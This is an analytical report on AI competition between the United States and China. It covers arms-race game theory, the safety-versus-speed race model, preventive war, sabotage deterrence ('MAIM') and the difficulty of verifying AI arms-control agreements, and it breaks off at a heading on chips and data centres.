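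SIPRI says that wars now routinely involve AI-assisted targeting. In the war with Iran, the Pentagon said it struck more than 2,000 targets in four days, and the Financial Times reported that the Pentagon's Maven system, working with Anthropic's Claude, analysed data for these operations. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, thinks such reports almost certainly both exaggerate what AI contributed and frighten America's adversaries. In a security dilemma, that fear can matter more than whether the reports are accurate.

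The American and Chinese build-ups in military AI fit the definition of an arms race reasonably well. The Pentagon designed Replicator with China in mind, but it is harder to show that China's drone output responds to American programmes, because much of that output goes to ordinary customers. Russia's closest race is with Ukraine. Each side copies the other's drones, and Ukrainian producers release new versions within weeks.

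### Are general-purpose models part of an arms race?

Scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a label for AI competition as a whole, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a class of weapon, and private companies build the leading models, largely to sell them. Some scholars prefer "technology race", and many accept that such a race can include an arms race in military applications.

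Other sceptics doubt that governments are racing at all. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a state as racing if its main aim in AI policy is to be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best people at every kind of mental work. By that definition, the paper found no race in 2025, because governments were investing little in the most advanced models, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were giving away many strong models. The United States has also let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd during an arms race.

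Some of this evidence is out of date. In June 2026 the US government cut off all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's two newest models, and by July the White House was deciding which companies could use new models. The administration's stated strategy is to achieve "global AI dominance", and in September President Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Niall Ferguson sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers. The companies could keep racing each other even if both governments lost interest in competing.

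Companies also have commercial reasons to describe their business as a national contest. Anthropic has urged the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, and says that tighter export controls could give America about 11 times as much computing capacity as China's AI sector. Such controls may be good strategy, but they would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

"Technology race" describes this competition better than "arms race" does, because companies are building products with only partial direction from governments. But Chinese officials can't easily distinguish a commercial model from a weapon. A model that helps a bank find flaws in its software could also help an intelligence agency break into a Chinese power grid. Competition in general-purpose models can therefore create a security dilemma even if it isn't an arms race.

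### Nuclear arsenals

The nuclear-armed states had about 9,745 usable warheads in January 2026, some 130 more than SIPRI had estimated a year earlier. China's arsenal is growing fastest, but it rose only from about 600 to 620 warheads during 2025. Its missile force has changed more. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that China now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, and that the Pentagon believes China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. Even if China had 1,000 warheads by 2030, its stockpile would be only about a quarter the size of the American or Russian one.

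There are signs that countries are reacting to their rivals' weapons, which is what defines an arms race. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that nuclear advocates in the United States want to put more warheads on existing missiles because of China's new deployments. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, so neither country has to stay within its limits. Practical problems are slowing both countries. America's new Sentinel missile is at least four years late and about 81% over its original cost, while Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years late and has failed most of its flight tests.

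AI has played at most a small part in this so far. Kristensen and Korda say analysts assume that nuclear forces use it mainly for supporting work, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance. Countries tend to add weapons when they fear losing the ones they have, so software that found Chinese launchers would increase the pressure on Beijing to build more. But China has other reasons to expand its arsenal, and no one has shown that AI explains any particular part of the growth.

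### Two versions of the same race

Whether governments can stop racing depends partly on what each would gain by racing alone. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to hold back or race. In each cell of this table, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
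| United States races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for the United States either way, and the same is true for China. So both race and get 1, although both would have gotten 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

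Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2, because a country that rushes may lose control of its own AI or provoke an attack. If either country holds back, the other now does better to hold back too, so mutual restraint becomes stable. But mutual racing is also stable, because holding back against a rival that races still brings 0. The outcome depends on what each government expects the other to do.

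If racing alone is worth x, and q is the probability that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 3q on average and racing is worth xq + (1 − q). Holding back is better when

q > 1 / (4 − x).

With x = 2, a government should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. With x = 2.5, it needs to be about 67% sure. If x is 3 or more, holding back is never the better choice, however sure the government is.

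Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the first table to represent a race that is very dangerous for both sides. They then cut x, the value of racing alone, from 4 to 3, because the leader might not get far enough ahead to dominate its rivals, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only in the narrow sense that racing is no longer better in every case. At x = 3, racing and holding back do equally well if the rival holds back, but racing does better if the rival races, so any doubt about the rival's restraint favours racing. They warn against putting much weight on the exact numbers, and their better argument concerns q. A government that races persuades its rival that restraint is hopeless, and so helps to cause the race it feared.

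Much of the dispute over AI racing is about these values. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays called for the United States to stay well ahead, expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to bring a decisive military advantage, which implies a high x. People who think the winner would probably lose control of its AI assign a low x. Some would also change the bottom right corner. If mutual racing risks human extinction, it might be worth −1 to each side. That is worse than being left behind, so a country should then hold back even if its rival doesn't.

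The calculation also changes if governments face the same choice repeatedly. In the first table, a country that breaks a truce gains 1 for a year, getting 4 instead of 3, and then loses 2 in every later year as both sides race. The prospect of those losses could be enough to keep the truce if each side can see when the other cheats. But if a one-year lead brought permanent dominance, the other side would have no later year in which to respond. A government that believes a lead would be decisive might therefore break the truce, even if the belief is wrong.

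### Trading safety for speed

Real developers can also cut some precautions and keep others. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a model of that choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). It works as follows:

1. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins.
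4. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, which leaves every team with 0.
5. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Consider two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − d, and that is also roughly what winning would be worth to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The follower stays behind only if this is at least as large, which means that the leader's safety can't exceed

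s = d / e.

With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity, the leader can take only 20% of full precautions, so the chance of a disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity reduces the chance to 60%, and tripling the lead instead reduces it to 40%.

More teams and more information each make the race more dangerous. These are the average chances of a disaster when μ and e are both 1.

| Number of teams | Teams know nothing about anyone's capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
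|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

Adding teams narrows the average gap between the best two. Information does harm because a close follower can see exactly how much safety it must give up to win, so the leader has to cut its own precautions to stay ahead. A team that knows nothing might be far ahead, so it has less reason to take risks. If natural differences in capability mattered twice as much (μ = 2), two teams without information would take full precautions.

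The result on information applies only to knowledge of capabilities, so it does not count against every kind of openness between rivals. The teams in the model cannot observe each other's precautions or agree to keep them. They also run a single race with one winner, whereas real companies release a series of models and can learn from minor accidents.

Later work has added some of what the model left out. Hatz describes a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can raise the overall risk, because developers who feel safer release less mature systems sooner. In that model, closely matched competitors are also particularly dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have only half as long to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it.

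Aschenbrenner uses similar reasoning to argue for racing. A country with a large lead could use part of it to work on safety, much as the leader in the model can take more precautions when d is larger. This would work only if espionage didn't erase the lead and the leader chose to use it for safety. But a wide American lead that made an accident less likely could also give China its strongest reason to attack.

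### How a race could lead to war

A state may start a preventive war because it expects to be much weaker later. Suppose that China's present position is worth 50 to its leaders, that a war now would leave them with 35 on average, and that they would have only 20 if the United States gained a decisive advantage. If they put the chance of that advantage at b, waiting is worth

50 × (1 − b) + 20 × b

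and war looks better once b exceeds 50%. An American promise to treat China generously might not help, because nothing would hold the United States to the promise after it had won. But if the danger of nuclear retaliation reduced the value of war to 10, waiting would be better at any b.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival's AI programme. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the programme, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. They think a government might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

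Niall Ferguson thinks a crisis over Taiwan is closer than most experts assume. Factories there make nearly all of the most advanced chips, which China can't produce at scale. Instead of invading or blockading the island, China could claim the right to collect customs duties on its imports and leave the United States to decide whether to resist by force. Ferguson compares 2026 to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb.

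The comparison also gives some reason for calm, because the Soviet Union responded to the American nuclear monopoly by building its own bomb, not by starting a war. China has reason to hope it can catch up too. Ferguson cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match its Mythos model within 6 to 18 months. Chinese leaders have less to gain by fighting now if they are confident they can close the gap.

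Rushing to deploy military AI could cause a war that nobody planned. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to build an "AI-first" fighting force. Shyam Sankar of Palantir, the company behind Maven, wants the armed forces to have new models within 30 days of their public release, which would leave little time for testing. If an untested system fired on a Chinese ship by mistake, China might reasonably take the attack as deliberate.

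War could also start because both sides expect to win. Suppose two states are disputing something worth 100, war would do damage worth 8 to each of them, and each gives itself a 60% chance of victory. Each expects to gain 52 by fighting, so neither will accept less than 52 in a settlement, but there is only 100 to divide. If each put its chance at 50%, each would accept 42 and they could avoid a war.

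Rendall and colleagues argue that AI makes such errors more likely, because no one can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, and tests of them are imprecise. One side might also have secretly broken into the other's networks. Two essays published in the same month illustrate the problem. Niall Ferguson wrote that China lags in AI and must feel insecure, while Charles Ferguson wrote that China's AI industry was approaching parity and that the country was far ahead in drones. The essays partly describe different things, but a general would have to combine them into one estimate of who would win.

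### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the threat of attack could prevent a race. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. If one country came close to building superintelligence alone, its rivals would disable the project. They would begin with covert sabotage and cyber attacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. Expecting this, no country would try to get far ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought that great powers were already in this position and that governments should make it more stable.

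Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the prediction into three claims and estimates how likely each is, given the ones before it:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70%).
- China then carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
- The United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60%).

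Multiplying these estimates gives about 25%. Raising each estimate by ten percentage points would give 39%, and lowering each by ten would give 15%.

Critics point out that AI development has no clear line for an attacker to enforce. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a company can enlarge its data centres and improve its models gradually, with no single step that seems worth a war. Delaney answers that vague limits can still deter. Russian pilots don't know exactly what would make NATO shoot them down, which probably makes them more careful.

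Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that as algorithms and chips improve, developers will eventually be able to train dangerous models without huge data centres, leaving fewer obvious targets. Sabotage could therefore delay development but probably not halt it permanently. Better security might also make the threat of sabotage more dangerous, because if cyber attacks no longer worked, a rival could stop a project only with missiles.

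Delaney notes that someone who wants MAIM to work should build data centres far from cities and avoid the highest level of cyber security, so that rivals can watch a project and disrupt it without killing many people. Weaker security would also make it easier for rivals to steal the model, which could speed up their programmes.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether MAIM or an open race carries the greater risk of nuclear war, and they think MAIM deserves more study. They prefer international agreements on safety, which would need a way to verify compliance. In their October 2026 paper with Rendall, they add loss of control to two older dangers of arms races, being overtaken and starting a war. A country could win the race and avoid war but still build an AI that it couldn't control.

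They also argue that China does not yet seem to be racing to superintelligence, so the United States should avoid provoking it. Their evidence is mostly what Chinese officials say and do in public, which would not reveal a secret programme. The advice is less persuasive to anyone who thinks China would race whatever the United States did.

### The danger of falling behind

Charles Ferguson takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that a country that keeps relying on expensive crewed ships and aircraft will lose to one that doesn't, because weapons that don't have to carry people can be smaller, cheaper and more numerous, and only AI can coordinate hundreds of thousands of them a day. He blames the American failure to defeat Iran on such weapons, and says that Ukraine is holding off a much larger army because it adapts faster. Ukraine reported more than 800,000 successful drone strikes in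 2025.

This argument is strong in the case of extended deterrence, because restraint by the defending side alone could make war more likely. If China's drones improved while Taiwan's and America's did not, an invasion would be more likely to succeed, and deterring it would require a higher probability of American intervention.

But most of Ferguson's evidence concerns drones and the software that guides them. It supports buying weapons that would defeat an invasion, but is much less relevant to whether the United States should hurry towards superintelligence. A government could buy 300,000 drones and still test its most powerful models slowly. A country doesn't need the world's most capable model to stop a landing craft, although the two policies overlap because better general-purpose models can help design weapons and plan attacks.

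### What happened after earlier arms races

Political scientists have tried to settle whether arms races make war more likely by counting cases. In 1979 Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71.

Critics soon found problems with this comparison. Many of Wallace's wars were parts of the two world wars, so he counted the same events several times. If Germany's war with Britain and its war with France had the same causes, they were not independent evidence that arms races lead to war. In 1983 Paul Diehl measured build-ups differently and found that only about a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war, while most wars began without one. Susan Sample later reanalysed the evidence and found that build-ups did make disputes more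 likely to escalate, but that the link largely disappeared after 1945.

Nuclear weapons plausibly explain that change, since they made war between major powers far more destructive. If so, they may still make such a war less likely today, unless a leader comes to believe, because of AI, that a nuclear-armed enemy can no longer retaliate.

Even a strong correlation would not prove that arms races cause wars. States that already expect to fight have good reason to arm, so the rivalry may produce both the weapons and the war. Studies of disputes also miss any crisis that a build-up prevented. The record supports treating an arms race between hostile powers as a warning sign, but it doesn't show whether a war over Taiwan would be less likely if Washington bought fewer drones. The findings apply even less to general-purpose AI models, since the researchers counted military build-ups and not commercial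 products.

### What the race means for allies

America's allies are arming too. SIPRI reports that military spending in 2025 rose by 24% in Germany, 23% in Poland and 9.7% in Japan. These countries have reason to fear Russia or China, and to doubt that the United States would defend them. A stronger United States would ease some of that doubt. If AI helped American forces stop an invasion or limit the damage to American cities, a president would risk less by defending an ally.

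Allies fear what the political scientist Glenn Snyder called abandonment, when the guarantor fails to help, and entrapment, when it drags the ally into a war the ally didn't want. Reducing one risk can increase the other. Suppose an ally faces a 10% chance of attack and would lose 200 units if abandoned. If an AI arms race raised the probability of American intervention from 50% to 70%, the ally's expected loss from abandonment would fall from 10 units to 6. If the ally would lose 100 units in a war between the United States and China over AI, raising its chance of being drawn into such a war by 4 percentage points would cancel that benefit.

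The balance of benefits and dangers from American AI progress differs between allies. Estonia worries mainly about Russia, which is far behind in AI, so it might benefit without facing much of the danger. Japan hosts American bases that China would have reason to strike in a war over Taiwan, even one that began as a dispute about chips. Japan would have little control over the pace of American AI development, even though that pace could help cause such a war.

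MAIM would give allies another reason to worry. Some are offering land and electricity for American data centres in return for access to the best models. If China decided to disable an American AI project, it might see a data centre in an allied country as a safer target than one in Texas. The United States would then have to decide whether to risk war with China over a data centre outside its own territory.

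## Why is restraint in AI harder to verify than limits on missiles?

An agreement to slow the race could spare leaders such choices, but neither Washington nor Beijing would hold back for long without good evidence that the other was too. Verification means using inspections, sensors or data to check whether a party is keeping an agreement. American and Soviet officials spent decades learning to verify limits on nuclear weapons, and they succeeded largely because missiles are big, expensive and slow to build.

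### What inspectors could count

The SALT I agreement of 1972 limited American and Soviet long-range missiles, and each country used satellites to count the other's silos. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could miss, so both governments had to admit inspectors. Under New START they also exchanged data from missile tests. Rakotoarimanga (2026) explains in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* that all these methods depended on weapons being visible and tied to physical sites. But a software update can change what a command system does without altering anything a satellite or an inspector could see.

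Software is also easy to copy. Inspectors can watch workers cut up a missile, but they can't confirm that every copy of an AI model has been deleted. According to Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a state trying to defeat controls built into AI chips would have to tamper with a large number of chips to train a forbidden model, but might need to compromise only one device to smuggle out a finished one. The methods for training better models are even harder to secure, because they are often small pieces of knowledge, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026).

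A single violation could therefore matter more than it did with missiles. Ten hidden missiles change very little when two countries have 1,000 each, but the owner of one hidden AI model could run as many copies as its chips allowed.

### When cheating pays

Suppose that a government gains A by cheating undetected and loses L if the other side catches it in time to respond, both compared with keeping the agreement. If d is the probability of timely detection, cheating is worth, on average,

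(1 − d) × A − d × L

and the government does better to comply when

d > A / (A + L).

| Gain from undetected cheating (A) | Loss if caught in time (L) | Detection probability needed (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 80% |
| 99 | 1 | 99% |

A few extra missiles might belong in the top row. A model that brought lasting military dominance would belong in the bottom row, where inspectors would have to catch nearly every attempt, and catch it early. If inspectors eventually uncovered 90% of violations, but half of those only after the cheater had finished the model and copied it, d would be 45%. A cheater that had finished the model might also be too strong to punish, which would reduce L.

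False accusations raise the threshold further because they make honesty less attractive. With A = 1 and L = 4, if inspectors wrongly accused an honest government 10% of the time and it then suffered the full loss, the detection probability needed would rise from 20% to 28%. False accusations are a bigger worry with software than with missile silos because the evidence is easier to misread.

L depends on what the other side does after it discovers the cheating. The American strategist Fred Iklé argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection alone would not deter a violator. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recounts Iklé's distinction between measures that only restore the military balance and measures that also punish the violator. A cheater who expects only restoration stands to gain if undetected and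 to break even if caught, so L is zero. Even certain detection would then make cheating pointless without leaving the cheater worse off.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, is more hopeful, because a return to an open race can serve as a punishment. In Gan's worked example, a mutual pause in AI development is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance is worth 3.2, and a race is worth 1. A country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 (A) if it succeeds and loses 1.5 (L) if it is caught, so a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter it. But a rival that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Healey's distinction between deterring Russians and reassuring Europeans applies here as well, since monitoring that deters a rival that weighs the odds may be far too weak to reassure the country that keeps its word.

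Gan also shows why a pause could become harder to police as it goes on. Both countries stop developing more capable models but keep installing chips, so a secret programme that starts later has more computing power and catches up sooner. In the example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position if it started cheating on the first day, but less than six if it started after two years. Monitoring that had a 32% chance of catching it in 12 months would have only about a 17% chance in under six. Inspectors would have to double their efforts to keep the chance at 32%, and after about 19 months the cost of monitoring would exceed what the countries gain from the pause. Halving that cost would extend this to about 32 months.

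Gan chose these values for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. But the general point holds as long as chips accumulate, so a long pause would probably need to limit the number of chips as well as their use.

### Seeing enough without seeing too much

More inspections would raise d, but inspectors may also learn things unrelated to the agreement. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state could use the information to win a war or an arms race. If detecting cheating requires more access than the inspected state can safely allow, no agreement will satisfy both sides.

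Suppose that China could safely allow enough access for a 60% chance of detecting cheating, and that any more access would show American planners how to disable its data centres. If a 20% chance of detection were enough to deter China from cheating, the two governments could agree on any level between 20% and 60%. If deterrence required an 80% chance, no level of access would both deter cheating and keep the data centres safe.

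Iraq obstructed weapons inspections even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Both Iraq and the United States would have been better off if inspectors had confirmed the suspension, but the United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors looking for weapons needed to enter the palaces where Saddam lived and question the security office that protected him. Iraq obstructed those visits in particular, and senior American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons. Washington could make the same mistake if China turned inspectors away from a data centre.

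Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that verify a limit without exposing other military secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting INF inspectors go anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. It later proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile as it left the factory without revealing the design of permitted ones.

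Coe and Vaynman also conclude that if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, rivals could always make a deal, however tempting cheating was. Monitoring could then be close to perfect, and a country that immediately detected its rival's cheating would be no worse off than if it had never signed. So the 99% in the table does not by itself rule out an agreement on AI. But governments would have to open up almost completely, and they would do so only if inspectors could see very little beyond compliance. A real agreement would have to overcome both the financial cost of inspections, which Gan counts but Coe and Vaynman treat as negligible, and the danger of exposing secrets, which Gan leaves out.

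### Weapons that resemble ordinary products

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examined how the civilian uses of 24 military technologies affected efforts to control them. Inspectors have to look more closely at a weapon that resembles a civilian product. They are also likely to see more secrets if armed forces and businesses use the technology for many purposes.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
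|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell from civilian versions | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: limits with few obstacles | Warships: limits that states checked through their own intelligence |
| Hard to tell from civilian versions | Nuclear material: limits with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since the 1970s: almost no limits |

Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and whose inspection would expose too much about a country's other military capabilities. Anti-satellite weapons fall into this zone, and three rounds of superpower talks on them failed between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so the Soviet Union repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in a ban. The United States insisted that the shuttle was civilian but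 struggled to find a way to prove it. Nuclear plants are just as ambiguous, since the same equipment can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, but governments accept inspectors because inspecting a plant reveals little about the rest of their armed forces.

How hard a technology is to verify can change over time. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, when the Soviet Union launched its military missiles and its space rockets from similar sites. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in silos. Vaynman and Volpe think this change made SALT I possible, whereas Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. The two explanations are compatible, because better satellite images help most when military and civilian sites look different.

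Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to stay in the dead zone. The signs of military use would lie deep in the code, and governments would be reluctant to show that code because it might reveal the workings of many other systems. The extrapolation is reasonable, but AI was not one of their 24 cases. They studied weapons and the vehicles that carry them and excluded components such as microprocessors, so their evidence has little bearing on limits on the chips that AI needs.

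### Watching the chips

In *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article, Daley (2026) applies this scholarship to computing power, or "compute", and places it between missile silos and biotechnology in ease of verification. Thousands of chips in one place need buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity, all of which an outsider can see. But the same chips may serve a bank and an intelligence agency on the same day.

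Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let monitors check it. Neither country would have to stop training, and each would get warning of the other's large runs. But the monitors might learn how quickly the other country could mobilise its computing power in a war, where its bottlenecks were and how its leading laboratory worked.

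The size of a training run is also an imperfect guide to how dangerous the model is. If better methods halved the computing power needed to train a given model every year, after three years a run at one-eighth of the limit would produce a model the limit was meant to cover. Some models also become more capable without a new training run by using more computing power when they answer questions. Aarne and Petrie accept that any technical threshold will be imperfect but think governments could monitor and renegotiate it. They expect small amounts of unregistered computing power to escape control without undermining limits on the most powerful models. This is reassuring only if the most dangerous models continue to need the most chips.

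Daley thinks better monitoring technology may not solve the verification problem, because AI that can spot a hidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking data. A government that fears this will share less, which leaves its rival less certain and gives opponents of the agreement a reason to demand more access. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept rather than a scientific calculation. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspections.

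Daley proposes letting the inspected country check what monitors had collected and kept, though no one has shown that this would work against a determined state. The leading country might still refuse if it expected its lead to become permanent. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A narrower gap might make Washington more willing to negotiate, but in Gan's model it would also leave less time to respond to cheating. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 4.4 when Gan gives it as much computing power as the leader.

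### The case against AI arms control

Michaela Dodge of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and the physicist Michael Hochberg argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) that negotiation would be worse than useless. They say American courts would enforce an agreement in the United States while the Chinese Communist Party ignored it in China. China is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down.

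They also call AI arms control a "category error", because arms control limits things that inspectors can count, while the same AI model can write a legal brief and then help plan a cyber attack with no change in any inventory. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument and that they edited it. They would instead keep chips and chip-making tools away from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and develop American AI as fast as possible.

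Their argument about counting is strong against any agreement to limit AI in general. It is in slight tension with their own policy, because export controls also depend on knowing where chips go. They acknowledge that current controls leak, citing Singapore's fraud charges against three men over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. A leaky export control can still slow a rival, but under a treaty each side has to be convinced that the other is complying, which is a harder test.

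The argument about Chinese cheating depends on d and L. If China kept to a mutual pause, the United States would keep its lead, so the pause would favour China only if China cheated without being caught or punished. Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, but they also say that the other powers knew about them and lacked the will to respond. Coe and Vaynman report that British and French officials thought intrusive inspections in Germany had worked, and that the British began to worry as the inspectors withdrew. Versailles is therefore better evidence for Iklé's warning about weak responses than for the claim that inspectors can't find violations.

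Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that China and Russia want to overturn the existing order, so they do not share the American interest in stability. Yet an analysis in War on the Rocks that looked beyond the American–Russian experience found that states have managed arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones. Rivals with opposing goals can still both want to avoid a particular accident. If Trachtenberg is right about Chinese and Russian aims, agreements will have to rest on narrow shared interests like this.

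### Limiting uses instead

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments might do better to regulate how states use AI than what AI they have. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 similarly banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession. They concede that under this approach a state can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

That drawback may not be fatal to a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, because d matters less if A is very small. Inspectors would have almost no chance of finding the forbidden software beforehand, or of proving that an officer's decision was more than a formality, so the first visible violation might be a launch. But a secret automatic system would not deter anyone, and submarines can already ensure retaliation with less risk of an accidental war. If a government believes that automation would leave it worse off, A is negative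 and the government will comply without any inspections.

Most of Dodge and Hochberg's case doesn't apply to such a ban, which would not slow American companies, hand technology to China or require anyone to count models. But it would achieve less than a broader agreement, since it would not limit the race in drones and general-purpose models. A leader who was losing a war might also come to see more value in an automated threat, which would raise A, and there would be no inspectors to detect the change.

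Even a narrow limit can be very hard to verify. If a state successfully violated a ban on using AI to break into nuclear command systems, it might be able to disarm its rival, so it would do everything possible to hide the attempt. Governments will probably find it easiest to limit uses that neither side has much reason to want, but those are also the uses where a formal agreement changes least.

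Some preparation would be worthwhile even if the sceptics are right about China today. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that the United States and China first tell each other where their major AI data centres are and what their models can do. This would help each judge whether the other was close to something dangerous, and give both some practice before they attempted limits. Satellite images can confirm where a large data centre is, but a government's account of its models would be much harder to trust.

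### What allies could gain or lose

Inspecting a country that has promised to defend its allies can make that promise less credible. Britain promised in the Treaty of Locarno to help defend France against Germany. By the early 1930s some British stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and British officials resisted arms inspections partly because France would see "the nakedness of the land" and conclude that the promise was worthless. Inspections under an AI agreement might show that the United States had fewer usable drones or less spare computing capacity than its allies believed. An ally would be wise to want that information for its own planning, but would not want Russia or China to have it.

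Inspectors might also visit the allies. Daley notes that an agreement would work only if other countries that host AI chips cooperated. West Germany faced a similar demand in 1967, during talks on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and worried that Soviet inspectors would steal its industrial secrets. But its officials saw that inspections would also show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, which gave Moscow less reason to attack. Japan could benefit in the same way if inspectors reassured China about a data centre near Tokyo.

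The limits themselves could make an ally less safe. In the earlier invasion example, if an agreement took away enough of the defender's drones to raise the attacker's chance of success from 60% to 75%, the probability of intervention needed to deter the attack would more than double. Equal limits on the attacker's drones might prevent this, but only if the attacker complied. An American promise not to use AI to hunt for Chinese missiles could calm a crisis over Taiwan, but the United States would lose whatever credibility it gained from being able to limit damage to its own cities.

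A pause in developing the most powerful models that applied to everyone would preserve the American and Chinese lead, which would be a problem for allies trying to depend less on Washington. European developers might have to stop before they caught up, and their governments would then have even more reason to ask for guaranteed access to American models.

Despite these losses, allies would gain from a lower risk of war between the United States and China. An agreement that made American intervention less likely could still leave an ally better off if it reduced the risk of entrapment enough. Japan has more to gain from such an agreement than Estonia because it is more exposed to a war between the two powers.

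Dodge and Hochberg advise Washington to refuse to negotiate and to put "focused pressure on U.S. allies" to keep technology from China. Allied companies would then lose sales under a policy that their governments had not chosen. But those governments have some influence, because the United States depends on allied chip factories and equipment. Vaynman and Volpe note that countries without nuclear weapons won concessions in return for joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Allies could similarly ask for a say in where inspectors go, or for exemptions for defensive weapons, before agreeing to enforce limits that Washington and Beijing had negotiated.

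## Which verification methods exist, and how ready are they?

An inspector of AI has to find out whether a government used its computers as it said it did, and whether it has others that it didn't mention. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break this into four checks:

- Did the developer produce its declared models in the way it described?
- Do those models obey the rules?
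- Are known data centres doing any undeclared work?
- Are there any hidden data centres?

A cheater has to defeat only one of these checks. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, a cheater would build one, and d, the probability of timely detection, would be about 20%.

Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four checks. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The scheme covers work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months, such as training the most powerful models, but a lot of military AI is much smaller.

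### Chips and data centres

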